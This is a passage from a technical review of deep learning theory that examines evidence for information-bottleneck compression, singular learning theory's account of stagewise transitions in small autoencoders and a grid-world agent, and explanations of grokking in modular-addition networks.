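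They found the same relationship in a noisy version of the original tanh network. In its fifth layer, I(X;T) rose early in training while the representations spread out. It began to fall around epoch 80, when the representations started to form clusters, and fell further as the tanh units saturated and pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the layer's range. Each cluster consisted mostly of inputs with the same label.

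In a further experiment, Goldfeld and colleagues suppressed the clustering by adding a regulariser that kept the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and close to length 1, which stopped most units from saturating. Tight clusters no longer formed, and the compression disappeared apart from small early fluctuations. Test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the network that compressed. The test loss did not rise, whereas without the regulariser it started to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two of the layers were compressing. The difference in accuracy is small and the regulariser changes more than I(X;T), so this is only modest evidence that preventing compression helps, but it is better evidence that a network can generalise well without compression.

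Clustering also explains why the activation function affects compression without fully determining it. In the ReLU version of the network, many activations gathered at zero, but others moved apart on the unbounded positive side, and the two effects roughly cancelled. A linear version compressed without saturating because it projected the inputs onto fewer dimensions, where they formed clusters, though its accuracy was only 89%. The linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied did not compress, but their task was different and had no distinct classes to form clusters.

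In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, measurements of whole layers did not show the effect. Even with only two bins per unit, almost all of the 10,000 test images had their own binned pattern, so the entropy stayed near its maximum. But after a single epoch, representations of the same digit were already closer together in the last two layers than representations of different digits.

### Exact information in quantised networks

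Lorenzen and colleagues trained the original architecture on the original task with activations rounded to 8 bits. They did 50 runs with tanh and 50 with ReLU, each lasting 8,000 epochs. Both versions reached accuracies similar to those of networks without rounding.

| Part of the network | Tanh version | ReLU version |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | Fitting, then compression | Fitting, then compression |
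| Last hidden layer | Fitting, interrupted by a brief compression, then compression | Fitting, with a slight further rise in I(X;T) after about 1,800 epochs |
| Earlier hidden layers | Almost constant | Fitting, with little or no compression |

Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that the original finding was not just an artefact of binning, and that Saxe and colleagues were right about ReLU networks on this task. Compression in the output layer is the least surprising part of the result, because a confident two-class classifier gives nearly the same output to every input in a class. The claim about hidden layers is more interesting, but the exact calculation supports it for only one layer of the tanh network.

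The number of rounding levels still affected the results. With 4 bits, more layers separated on the information plane, much as they do with coarse bins, but the networks also fitted the data less well. A coarse estimator can therefore miss differences between activations that the network needs to fit the data.

They then trained ReLU networks on MNIST with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 units. These narrow networks showed small compression phases at around epoch 1,500, but their accuracy peaked at about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their mutual information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last. On MNIST, the most accurate networks were therefore those in which this method could detect the least compression.

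### How well the input can be reconstructed

In *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, Schneider and Prabhushankar (2024) replaced mutual information with a more practical measure, how accurately a second network (a decoder) can rebuild the input from a layer's activations. They trained a linear classifier and two convolutional networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-10, on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. At each of several points during training, they trained a new decoder and recorded its reconstruction error.

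The error stayed nearly constant for the first few iterations, then fell, then rose again towards the end of training while accuracy continued to improve. This pattern was clearest near the output and not noticeable in layers close to the input. The final rise resembles the compression phase, and it appeared in networks with ReLU activations. But the error is a different measure, since the activations may still contain information that a particular decoder cannot use.

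Schneider and Prabhushankar also proved that the reconstruction error falls and then rises in a simple model, a linear classifier followed by the softmax function, which turns the classifier's outputs into class probabilities. Every class has some examples with strong features and some with weak ones. At the start, all outputs are the same, so they contain no information about the input. The probability of the correct class then grows faster for the strong examples, so both the class and the feature strength can be inferred from the output. Later the probability for the weak examples catches up, and feature strength becomes hard to recover.

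The sigmoid function, the two-class version of softmax, provides a numerical example. Suppose the weak and strong examples have feature values of 1 and 3. With a weight of 0, both get a probability of 0.5. With a weight of 1, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.95. With a weight of 5, they are 0.993 and almost exactly 1. Raising the weight from 1 to 5 makes the classifier more confident, but it also makes the weak and strong examples harder to tell apart from their probabilities, and the difference between them has nothing to do with the label.

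### Whether input compression occurs

Nothnagel and Geiger provide the broadest reliable measurements so far, from the small layers of their 375 binary networks. The networks cover 125 configurations, each trained three times for 3,000 epochs, on the original synthetic task, MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They define a compression factor as the drop from the peak of I(X;T) to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the peak. If I(X;T) peaks at 4 bits and averages 3 bits over the last 50 epochs, the factor is 25%.

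Some compression appeared on every dataset, and in a large majority of experiments the compression factor was at least 25%. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, I(X;T) in the last hidden layer ended just above log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The layer had mostly reduced the images to ten patterns, one for each digit, which resembles neural collapse, the convergence of same-class representations late in training.

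Compression is much easier to produce with binary units than with ordinary ones, because each binary unit merges all the inputs on one side of its threshold. Evidence from large ordinary networks is more mixed. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For each layer, they measured what share of the variance in the layer's input a linear decoder could recover from its output. They repeated the measurement with random weights in that layer to separate the effect of training from that of the architecture.

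The trained weights preserved less than random weights in 10 of the 13 networks, but the differences were small. The average difference over layers ranged from a decrease of 0.103 in AlexNet to an increase of 0.039 in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. Four of the ten decreases were 0.01 or less, which Spiridonov and colleagues regard as too small to separate from the effect of the decoder.

They also copied single properties of the trained weights into random layers. Copying how often each unit was active lowered recoverability in all 13 networks, as did copying the singular values, which set how strongly a layer responds to different patterns in its input. Copying the singular vectors, which determine what those patterns are, raised recoverability in 11 networks. So training tends to produce patterns that preserve more of the input, but it also tends to silence units and make layers respond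 unevenly to different patterns, which preserves less. The net effect depends on the architecture.

Some, but not all, networks therefore compress their inputs, including networks that actually lose information because of rounding or noise. For ordinary networks, it is safer to say that inputs from the same class become harder to tell apart.

### Whether it forms a distinct late phase

The compression factor is positive whenever I(X;T) ends below its highest value, even if the fall came early, so it does not show when compression happened. One of Nothnagel and Geiger's MNIST networks did most of its compression in the first 100 of 3,000 epochs. In a CIFAR-10 network, I(X;T) fell faster than I(T;Y) rose, which suggests that fitting came after much of the compression. In a FashionMNIST network, I(X;T) in the last hidden layer fell and then rose again towards the end.

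Other experiments do show late compression. The tanh networks of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby and of Lorenzen and colleagues compressed after fitting, and the reconstruction error in Schneider and Prabhushankar's networks rose late in training. But compression overlapped with fitting in the experiment with 70 irrelevant inputs, and clustering in the MNIST network of Goldfeld and colleagues was visible after one epoch. The order of fitting and compression depends on the task, the architecture and the measure.

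The training objective can also produce the two phases directly. In *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference*, Herwana and Kadian (2022) trained a network on MNIST to minimise a version of the information bottleneck objective, and their estimate of I(X;T) rose and later fell. This loss penalised information about the input, so the result provides little evidence about networks trained only to predict labels.

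Even where a late compression phase exists, it is a poor candidate for explaining a sudden drop in the loss, because in the original experiments compression came after most of the learning.

### Whether SGD noise causes it

The evidence is clearly against this claim as a general explanation. The most direct evidence is that compression occurs under full-batch gradient descent, which has no noise to drive diffusion. Schneider and Prabhushankar also proved that reconstruction error rises without noise, in a classifier that follows the average gradient over the whole dataset. Growing weights are enough to cause both effects, by pushing tanh units towards their limits in the first case and class probabilities towards 1 in the second.

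SGD noise could still affect how fast or how far a particular network compresses. Saxe and colleagues tested small networks and described noise as not a primary factor, which is weaker than saying it has no effect. But observing either the switch in the gradients or the fall in I(X;T) is not evidence that the other occurred.

### Whether it produces generalisation

Nothnagel and Geiger compared I(X;T) at the end of training with accuracy on held-out data, across networks with different random starts and amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Compression lowers I(X;T), so if it improved accuracy, the correlation would be negative. The table gives some of their rank correlations for the last hidden layer.

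| Dataset | Network | Correlation between I(X;T) and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Wide first layer, then layers of 20, 20, 20 and 10 units | −0.76 |
| MNIST | Hourglass, narrowest in the middle | +0.78 |
| FashionMNIST | Bottleneck before the last hidden layer | +0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard LeNet5, a small convolutional network | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet5 with varied layer widths | +0.49 |

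Of the 19 reported correlations, 16 are statistically significant, 12 of them positive and 4 negative. Some come from different layers of the same networks, so they are not independent, and two come from layers too wide for reliable estimates. Still, the correlation changes sign even between architectures trained on the same dataset, so input compression cannot reliably indicate good generalisation.

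A layer with low I(X;T) may have dropped information that the network needs, not just irrelevant details. In a small LeNet5 trained on CIFAR-10, stronger weight decay steadily increased compression (lowered I(X;T)), while accuracy rose as overfitting decreased and then fell as the network began to underfit. The correlation between compression and accuracy would therefore support the theory over the first part of that range but contradict it over the last part. Weight decay also affects accuracy in other ways, so even the supportive part would not show that compression caused the improvement.

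Losing input information can be a disadvantage when a network must later learn another task. Schneider and Prabhushankar found that when a classifier was going to be retrained on a second task, it was better to stop training on the first task well before accuracy peaked. Later training removed details that the first task did not require but the second could have used.

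## Controlled experiments on transitions between regions of the loss landscape

Singular learning theory has a cleaner test case than the information bottleneck. Chen and colleagues studied an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) small enough that theory, posterior sampling and SGD can be compared directly. They derived a formula for its expected loss and exact values of λ for its best solutions.

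The network receives six features but has only two hidden units. Each input contains one feature, picked at random, with a size between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. The output is

ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W has two rows and six columns and b is a list of six biases. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that represents one feature. When feature j has size x, output i is ReLU(x Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bᵢ), so two features interfere with each other if their arrows are less than 90° apart.

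### Why the solutions are regular polygons

Four arrows of length 1, each at right angles to the next, do not interfere, because the dot product of any two is zero or negative and the ReLU turns negative values into zero. With zero biases, the network perfectly reproduces the four corresponding features and does not represent the other two.

A fifth or sixth arrow must be within 90° of its neighbours. The best weights then use longer arrows and negative biases, which cancel most of the interference. In the six-arrow solution, each arrow has length 1.32 and each bias is −0.62. A feature of size 1 produces 1.13 at its own output, 0.25 at the outputs of its two neighbours and zero at the rest.

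The arrows form a regular polygon because of symmetry. If they all have the same length, bias and spacing, changing any one of them has the same effect on the loss. The angles between them must add up to 360°, so when the gradient is the same for every angle, the angles do not change. That leaves two equations, one for the shared length and one for the shared bias, and any solution is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. Symmetry alone does not guarantee that a solution exists. For networks with as many vertices as features, Chen and colleagues found solutions for five, six, seven and eight vertices, but none for larger numbers up to 203 that are not multiples of four.

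For the six-feature network, they catalogued 18 families of level points. Many are incomplete squares, in which a large negative bias keeps one or more outputs at zero. In others, the network outputs a constant 1/12 for a feature it does not represent. This is the feature's average value, so it is the best constant guess. It lowers the loss by 0.007 compared with an output of zero.

### The shift from five vertices to six

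The pentagon and the hexagon are the two arrangements in the earlier crossover example. The pentagon does not represent one of the six features, which accounts for 0.0556 of its total loss of 0.0687. The hexagon represents all six features imperfectly but has a lower loss.

The values of λ come from counting parameters. The network has 18, and rotating all the arrows together does not change the loss, so the hexagon fixes 17 directions in parameter space and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary within limits without affecting the loss, which frees three more directions and gives λ = 14/2 = 7.

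The constant of 2.75 that moves the predicted crossover from 445 examples to 601 comes from the standard Gaussian prior that Chen and colleagues chose. The prior's contribution to the free energy is half the sum of the squared weights and biases, which is 6.38 for the hexagon and at least 3.62 for the pentagon.

To check the prediction, they sampled the posterior at many values of n, using ten datasets for each, and sorted the samples by number of vertices and number of positive biases. The shift appeared between 600 and 700 examples. Networks with fewer features also behaved as predicted. With four features, the square, which has zero loss, dominated at every n. With five, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon.

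The numerical match at 601 is less precise than it looks. The constant 2.75 leaves out other contributions, such as the curvature of the loss, and each unit of error in it moves the crossover by about 55 examples. The paper also defines the likelihood with half the squared error but uses the full squared error in the free energy formula. Including the half would move the predicted crossover to about 1,317. Either the sampling code used the full squared error, or the omitted constants favour the hexagon by about 6 units. The existence and direction of the transition are much better established than its predicted position.

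Below 400 examples the posterior is too spread out to sort reliably, so the experiment says little about transitions there.

### What SGD does in the same network

Chen and colleagues then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples. In one set of experiments, they started 30 runs near a square arrangement with high loss to make transitions easier to observe, but only about a quarter of the runs moved from one plateau to another. In another set, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100.

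The plateaus occurred at loss values in the catalogue, and those with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs. The estimates for the most degenerate arrangements were negative, so only their order is informative.

The stages are easier to follow if we count the features each arrangement represents. The losses below come from the network's formula. "Plus" marks the pentagon that outputs 1/12 for its missing feature.

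| Change | Loss | Seen in SGD? | Do the free energies cross as n grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature to two | 0.264 to 0.215, or 0.271 to 0.222 | Yes | Unclear |
| Two features to three | 0.208 to 0.160, or 0.215 to 0.167 | Yes | Yes |
| Three features to four | 0.153 to 0.104, or 0.160 to 0.111 | Yes | Yes |
| Four features to five | 0.104 to 0.069 | Yes | Yes, near n = 380 |
| Pentagon to plus pentagon | 0.069 to 0.062 | Yes | Yes, near n = 1,600 |
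| Pentagon to hexagon | 0.069 to 0.048 | No | Yes, near n = 601 |

SGD therefore usually added one feature at a time, and the estimated LLC rose with each transition.

SGD never turned a pentagon into a hexagon, although the posterior provides the best evidence for that transition. At n = 1,000, the size of the training set, most posterior samples were hexagons. One obstacle is that the pentagon's unused weights can vary over a range without changing any output, so within that range the gradient doesn't move them toward forming a sixth vertex. The posterior sampler also had trouble reaching the hexagon on larger datasets. In one test with 4,000 examples, most of its chains started at the plus pentagon and rarely left.

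### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis after these experiments

The missing hexagon is consistent with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which claims only that each transition in SGD has a corresponding transition in the posterior. But it means that knowing where the posterior moves next is not enough to predict where SGD will go.

The two inconclusive cases are the changes from one feature to two, where slight changes to the estimated λ or the constants could remove the predicted crossings. The other observed changes are consistent with the prediction. They also fit the stricter rule that each successive transition must lower the loss by less per unit of λ than the one before, though the changes from three features to four and from four to five nearly break this rule.

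This agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because Chen and colleagues count a crossing whenever two regions swap order, even if a third region holds nearly all the posterior. The plain and plus pentagons swap at about n = 1,600. By the same formula, the hexagon then has more than 100 million times the weight of either, so someone sampling from the posterior would not see the swap.

The same pair gives a more direct test of whether SGD follows the posterior. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives the plain pentagon about 30 times the weight of the plus pentagon, and the samples also contained more plain pentagons. Yet SGD moved from the plain pentagon to the plus pentagon, which had a lower loss and a λ higher by 1.5, but less weight in the posterior for SGD's own dataset.

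The dataset also stayed the same size throughout each run, so an increase in n cannot have caused the stages. A weaker version of the hypothesis still holds. When SGD moves to a region with lower loss, that region usually has a higher λ, so there is some n at which the order of the two regions' free energies would swap. This pattern is useful, but it does not show that competition between free energies drives SGD.

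### Changing the true function

The posterior can also change abruptly when the function that generates the data changes while n stays fixed. Liam Carroll's *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, a page of talks and research, describes experiments of this type from a master's thesis on two-layer ReLU networks.

In one experiment, the true function was a sum of two ReLU units that responded to different directions in a two-dimensional input. Carroll gradually rotated the directions towards each other and sampled the posterior of a network with two hidden units at each angle. When the directions coincide, a single unit with twice the weight can reproduce the function, and the other can be switched off. The posterior strongly favoured this one-unit solution at that point, but it had already switched to it when the directions were about 36° apart, before one unit could reproduce the function exactly.

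The free energy formula describes this tradeoff between accuracy and complexity. The one-unit solution uses five effective parameters and the two-unit solution uses nine, so the one-unit solution can have lower free energy even if it is slightly less accurate. Because the loss is not analytic everywhere, dividing these counts by two gives only upper bounds on the complexity term in the free energy, not exact values of λ. The Gaussian prior may also have favored the simpler solution. The result persisted with a wider prior, but sampling became less stable.

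Carroll also studied a function made of three ReLU units whose directions are 120° apart. Reversing all three directions and adjusting the biases gives the same function, but the posterior put more weight on the original arrangement, possibly because of differences that λ does not capture. The original arrangement stayed dominant when Carroll strengthened one of the true units. The reversed arrangement stopped fitting, and its remaining weight disappeared once that unit was about twice as strong.

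These experiments support the theory's account of the posterior in nonlinear networks. They varied neither the number of training steps nor the sample size, so they do not directly test the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis.

### Regret in place of loss

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* extends singular learning theory to agents that learn from rewards. This setting has no correct labels, so regret replaces the loss. The regret G(w) is the highest expected reward that any policy in the model can achieve minus the expected reward of the policy with parameters w.

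The generalised posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ is the regret estimated from n episodes. The agent may have recorded those episodes under earlier policies, so the estimate weights each one by its probability under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For example, if an episode contains two moves, and the old policy gave each a probability of 0.5 while the candidate gives each 0.8, the episode has a weight of 0.64/0.25 = 2.56.

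The paper proves that the free energy of a region is again nG + λ log n to leading order, where λ now describes the volume of policies with nearly minimal regret. The proof covers the best policies if no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. For intermediate plateaus, it needs a further condition that must be checked case by case.

The generalised posterior also depends partly on a choice of definition, because it treats exp(−regret) as a likelihood. Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best policy unchanged but make the regret ten times larger, so the posterior would move to low-regret policies after fewer episodes. Any critical number of episodes therefore depends on the units of reward.

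In the experiment, a simulated mouse searches for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid and earns a larger reward for reaching it sooner. In the main setting, the cheese appears at a random position in 60% of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. There are only 14,520 combinations of positions, so the experimenters could calculate the regret exactly. They trained 25 convolutional networks from different random initializations and estimated the LLC during each stage.

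| Stage | Behaviour | Mean estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.4 (5.7) |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

The LLC estimate rose rapidly at each transition while the regret fell. The size of the weights grew steadily, so it alone does not explain these rises. The estimate was also not a linear function of regret.

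The LLC was also estimated using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. Stages 2 and 3 both have zero regret on those episodes, yet the estimate often jumped or changed slope between them. It therefore reflected a change in the network that was not visible in performance on those episodes, though these estimates were much noisier.

The experimenters had chosen the main setting because it produced the most runs with two transitions, and 23 of the 25 runs went through all three stages. In some other settings, the agent skipped stage 2. The free energy formula allows this, but the study did not use it to predict in which settings the agent would skip a stage. The study also did not predict when transitions would happen. A simple linear formula fitted the time between stages 1 and 2 very well, but the experimenters obtained it from the completed runs.

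Within stage 3, the LLC estimate gradually fell while the policy and its regret hardly changed. The theory allows such a fall, but it means that complexity can decrease as well as increase during training. The estimator's settings kept the sampler very close to each checkpoint, so changes in curvature may partly explain both the rises and the fall.

### What the linear baseline already explains

Removing the ReLU makes the autoencoder a linear network. If its features also differ in importance, gradient descent alone produces the plateaus, the drops in loss and the rise in complexity, as in the two-layer network of Saxe and colleagues. Loss would fall and complexity would rise in much the same way whether or not free energies affected SGD.

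The LLC can measure complexity where rank, the measure for linear networks, fails. In the autoencoder, λ distinguishes the square, the pentagon and the hexagon, which rank cannot do because WᵀW has rank 2 for all three. λ also rises between the two pentagons, even though they represent the same number of features. The mouse's policy has no obvious equivalent of rank.

In small models, researchers can check the theory of the posterior against known values of λ, and the theory does well. They can also find cases where lowering the loss and lowering the free energy require different changes to the parameters. The two pentagons in the autoencoder are one such case, and SGD lowered the loss. A change that comes after the training loss has levelled off would test the theory differently, because a further drop in that loss could not explain it.

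## Grokking as a test of both theories

Some networks fit their training data early but do well on new data only much later, a pattern called grokking. Alethea Power and colleagues first described it in 2022, in networks learning small arithmetic tasks. The standard example is addition modulo a prime p, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. With p = 53, 30 + 40 gives 17. There are 53² = 2,809 pairs, and experimenters usually train on 40% or 50% of them and test on the rest. Training accuracy soon reaches 100%, but test accuracy can stay low for tens or hundreds of thousands of further steps before it rises sharply.

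Grokking is a good test for both theories because the training loss is already near zero when the sudden change happens. According to singular learning theory, the network could be moving to a solution with nearly the same loss but a lower λ. According to the information bottleneck account, it could be discarding information about the inputs that the labels do not require. The training set stays the same size throughout, as in the autoencoder experiments, so a transition driven by increasing sample size cannot literally be the cause.

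### An LLC that rises and then falls

*Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies modular addition in networks simple enough to have formulas for λ. Each network has no biases and one hidden layer of K neurons, each of which squares its total input. It has p inputs for the possible values of the first number, p inputs for those of the second, and p outputs for the possible answers. The main experiment used p = 53, K = 1,024 and 100 copies of the network, each trained from a different random seed.

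Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once. The estimated LLC then rose to a peak and declined while accuracy on the held-out pairs climbed. Cullen and colleagues computed the estimate from training data alone, yet its curve closely followed the loss on the held-out pairs. The pattern also appeared with other values of p, widths, learning rates, and weight decay settings. The free energy formula allows this kind of change when the loss is constant.

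Cullen and colleagues also estimated the trace of the Hessian, which measures total curvature. It peaked before the network generalised and then fell, much like the LLC. The two measures diverged only after accuracy levelled off, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the trace began to rise. They suggest that weight decay was still simplifying the network then, while the loss became steeper along the directions still in use.

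The sampler's settings help explain both the agreement and the later split. The baseline settings were nb = 30 and κ = 5, so a direction in which the loss is quadratic with curvature h has an expected contribution to the estimate of ½ × h/(h + 1/6). When h is far below 1/6, this is about 3h, and the estimate is roughly proportional to the trace. If h is far above 1/6, the contribution levels off at ½, which is what such a direction contributes to the true λ.

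Suppose one direction steepens from h = 1 to h = 10 while another flattens from 0.1 to 0. The trace rises from 1.1 to 10, but the estimate falls from 0.62 to 0.49. The late split is therefore evidence that the LLC estimate contains information the trace lacks. But the split came after the network had generalised, so the experiment does not distinguish degeneracy from ordinary curvature during grokking.

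Cullen and colleagues found that estimates for the same trained model varied by orders of magnitude depending on κ and the step size. The absolute size of an estimate therefore means little, so they kept the settings fixed across runs and compared only the shapes of the curves and how the estimates scale.

They also connect the LLC to how long grokking takes. They measure grokking severity as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over a run, counting only runs that end with at least 95% validation accuracy. If validation accuracy stays at zero for 60% of a run and then jumps to 100%, the severity is about 0.6. Runs with larger learning rates had lower severity and a lower peak LLC. Their interpretation is that large steps steer SGD away from complex solutions, but they acknowledge that they have not derived this. A simpler explanation is that larger steps make every stage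 take fewer epochs, which by itself lowers the severity.

### Do the formulas give the generalising solution a lower λ?

The proposed explanation requires the memorising solution to have a higher λ than the generalising one. The values below come from substituting the main experiment's settings into the paper's formulas for both, a calculation the paper does not include.

| Solution | Formula for λ | Value at p = 53, K = 1,024 |
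|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 | 2,782.5 to 27,136 |
| Generalising, all neurons distinct | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Generalising, 343 distinct neurons | 343(3p − 1)/2 | 27,097 |

Taken at face value, the formulas give the generalising solution a value about three times higher than the top of the memorising range, but the explanation requires it to be lower.

The two formulas describe different models, however. In the memorising formula, the first layer is fixed at its random starting weights, and only the pK weights leading to the outputs count. This follows a common account of early training, in which the last layer fits the data before the hidden features have changed much. The generalising formula counts both layers. Each neuron has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights, but only 3p − 1 effective parameters, because doubling the incoming weights and dividing the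 outgoing ones by four leaves the network's output unchanged. Unfreezing the first layer at the memorising solution could raise that solution's λ considerably, so the comparison does not refute the claimed order either.

In this experiment, the formula gives the upper end of the memorising range, 27,136, rather than the lower end. Each hidden neuron computes (u + v)², where u is its weight for the first number and v its weight for the second. Sums of these squares can produce any function of the two numbers, so only the number of neurons limits the random features.

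The generalising value is too high for this task. The formula counts directions in parameter space that change the network's function, and at this width it counts 161,792. But 2,809 inputs with 53 outputs each give only 148,877 output values, so by the same method λ can be at most 74,438.5. The estimator uses the training loss, which lowers the limit further. About 1,124 training pairs allow some 59,600 directions and a λ of just under 30,000, whether the solution memorises or generalises. Cullen and colleagues call their formula a generic reference value and say that trained networks may fall below it.

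They also remark that if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct neurons, that smaller number should replace K. This could restore the expected order, but λ would fall below 27,136 only if the generalising network used at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons. In their scaling experiment, the final LLC estimate grew in proportion to the width, and they conclude that a wide network is not simply a small one with redundant neurons added. For the explanation to hold, the number of distinct neurons would therefore have to be a roughly constant fraction of the width, below about a third. Counting the distinct neurons in trained networks would test this directly.

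Cullen and colleagues treat the scaling experiment as support for the generalising formula because the final estimate was linear in both p and K. Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had already found in a 2023 hackathon project that the LLC of generalising modular-addition networks grows linearly with p. But the memorising value pK/2 is also linear in both p and K, so this scaling cannot show which formula describes the final network, and the evidence that λ falls during grokking comes from the estimates rather than the formulas.

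### Can free energy predict the waiting time?

A theory of grokking should ideally predict how long a network takes to go from memorising to generalising. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) hypothesised that the logarithm of this time depends linearly on the change in free energy between the two states. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, in which the rate of a reaction falls exponentially with the energy barrier that molecules must cross.

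Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. For those runs, the line fitted to the delay against the change in free energy had a consistent negative slope but fit poorly. The second experiment used 60 small autoencoders of the kind Chen and colleagues studied. The slope there was positive, but it became negative under a cruder method of detecting transitions, so Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive.

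Even a good fit in the first experiment would have been hard to interpret, because it is unclear which slope would support the hypothesis. The formula predicts that the delay increases with the free energy before the transition minus the free energy after it, but the text assumes that this difference is negative. The analysis also leaves out the 332 runs that did not grok in time, which removes the longest delays.

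More importantly, the experiment did not measure barriers. The time a ball takes to get from one valley to another depends on the height of the pass between them, which can't be worked out from the difference in the valleys' depths. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating free energy barriers as future work, so the idea that barriers set the delay remains untested.

In the same paper, a wide ReLU network that memorised a sine-wave fitting task had a lower estimated LLC than a simple generalising model built from sine and cosine terms. A low LLC is therefore not a general sign of generalisation. This does not contradict the explanation of grokking, which compares solutions within one network, because the two models had different architectures.

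The other result concerns polynomials. These are regular models, so their λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs covered a narrow range. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs creates new degeneracy. But two polynomials that agree on any interval agree everywhere, so the estimator more likely missed directions with very little curvature. For instance, on inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, the coefficient of x¹⁰⁰ has almost no effect on the loss.

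### Neural collapse and superfluous information

The most developed information bottleneck account of grokking depends on neural collapse, a pattern that classifiers often show late in training. The representations of training examples from the same class move closer to their average in the last hidden layer. The class averages spread out until they are as far apart as possible, and the weights of the final layer line up with them. The network then in effect assigns each example to the class with the nearest average.

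Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, argue that the contraction of representations within each class explains both grokking and input compression. Their central quantity, written v here, is the average squared distance between a representation and its class mean, after all representations are divided by the largest length any of them can have. It is defined over all possible inputs, not just the training set.

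Their first theorem bounds the test error. For two classes, let m be how far a class average lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. (This ignores any bias, and a class average on the wrong side counts as m = 0.) The probability of misclassifying an example from that class is then at most

v/(v + m²).

If m = 0.5, reducing v from 0.25 to 0.01 lowers the bound from 50% to about 4%. With more classes, the theorem adds one such term for each wrong class. With nine wrong classes, each with m = 0.5, the bound would be 35% at v = 0.01 and a meaningless 450% at v = 0.25.

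The second theorem concerns superfluous information, I(X;T|Y), the same measure of label-irrelevant information that Kawaguchi and colleagues used. To keep it finite, Sakamoto and Sato add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the rescaled representation. They prove that

I(X;T|Y) ≤ v/(2σ²) nats.

With σ = 0.1, the same fall in v lowers this bound from 12.5 nats to 0.5. With σ = 0.01, it lowers the bound from 1,250 nats to 50. The result therefore depends on the noise level the analyst chooses, as it does with kernel density estimates. The theorem makes precise the link between compression and clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues had observed.

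### Why the contraction might lag behind fitting

Training directly contracts only the representations of the training examples, whereas v covers all inputs. Sakamoto and Sato prove a bound on the difference between v and the variance on the training set. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples in a class. It also grows with the sizes of the weight matrices, so if the weights are large, collapse on the training set is only weak evidence of collapse on new inputs.

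Weight decay determines the timing. Suppose the last two layers are linear, with no nonlinear function between them. Gradient descent with small steps preserves any initial imbalance between their weight matrices, but weight decay slowly removes it. Once the layers are balanced, any variation in the output of the first of the two also appears in the network's output. The network already fits its labels by then, so examples of the same class must have nearly the same output, and the variation within each class has to disappear.

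Ignoring logarithmic factors, the theorem gives 1/η steps for fitting and 1/(αη) steps for collapse, where η is the learning rate and α is the strength of weight decay. At η = 0.001 and α = 0.01, fitting takes 1,000 steps and collapse takes 100,000. Weaker weight decay should therefore lengthen the delay without changing how quickly the network fits its data.

The theorem shows how many steps are enough for each process to finish. It does not rule out an earlier collapse, so the delay needs evidence from experiments. The proof also requires the squared loss, a smooth activation function, particular starting weights, and a first hidden layer with at least as many units as there are training examples.

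In the main experiment, Sakamoto and Sato trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST. They made its starting weights eight times the usual size, which is known to produce grokking on images. Early on, the network separated the training examples, but unseen examples of the same digit were widely scattered, and many fell on the wrong side of the decision boundary. After 100,000 steps, the training examples had contracted almost to points, the unseen ones were less scattered, and test accuracy was 88%.

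The training was repeated with different strengths of weight decay, using five random seeds for each. Within-class variance on the training set fell when test accuracy rose, not when the network first fitted that data. Stronger weight decay made both changes happen earlier, as the theory predicts.

The evidence on information is weaker. Mutual information was estimated from distances between neighbouring points, after the variables were compressed to four dimensions. The estimated superfluous information fell sooner with stronger weight decay, but at the two strongest settings it fell slightly later than the variance. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. A second measure of statistical dependence, which avoids estimating entropies, followed the variance more closely.

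These results support a connection between collapse, compression and grokking, but they do not show that compression causes generalisation. An upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds does not change, and a network may have a low test error long before the bound guarantees one. Even if compression increases and test error falls, the theorems describe both changes as results of the same contraction.

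Using v to explain test accuracy is also somewhat circular. If the network places some unseen 3s among the 8s, those errors add to the variance of the 3s. When the network begins to classify them correctly, the variance falls for that reason alone. Measuring the variance on training examples avoids this, but then the argument depends on the bound that connects the two variances.

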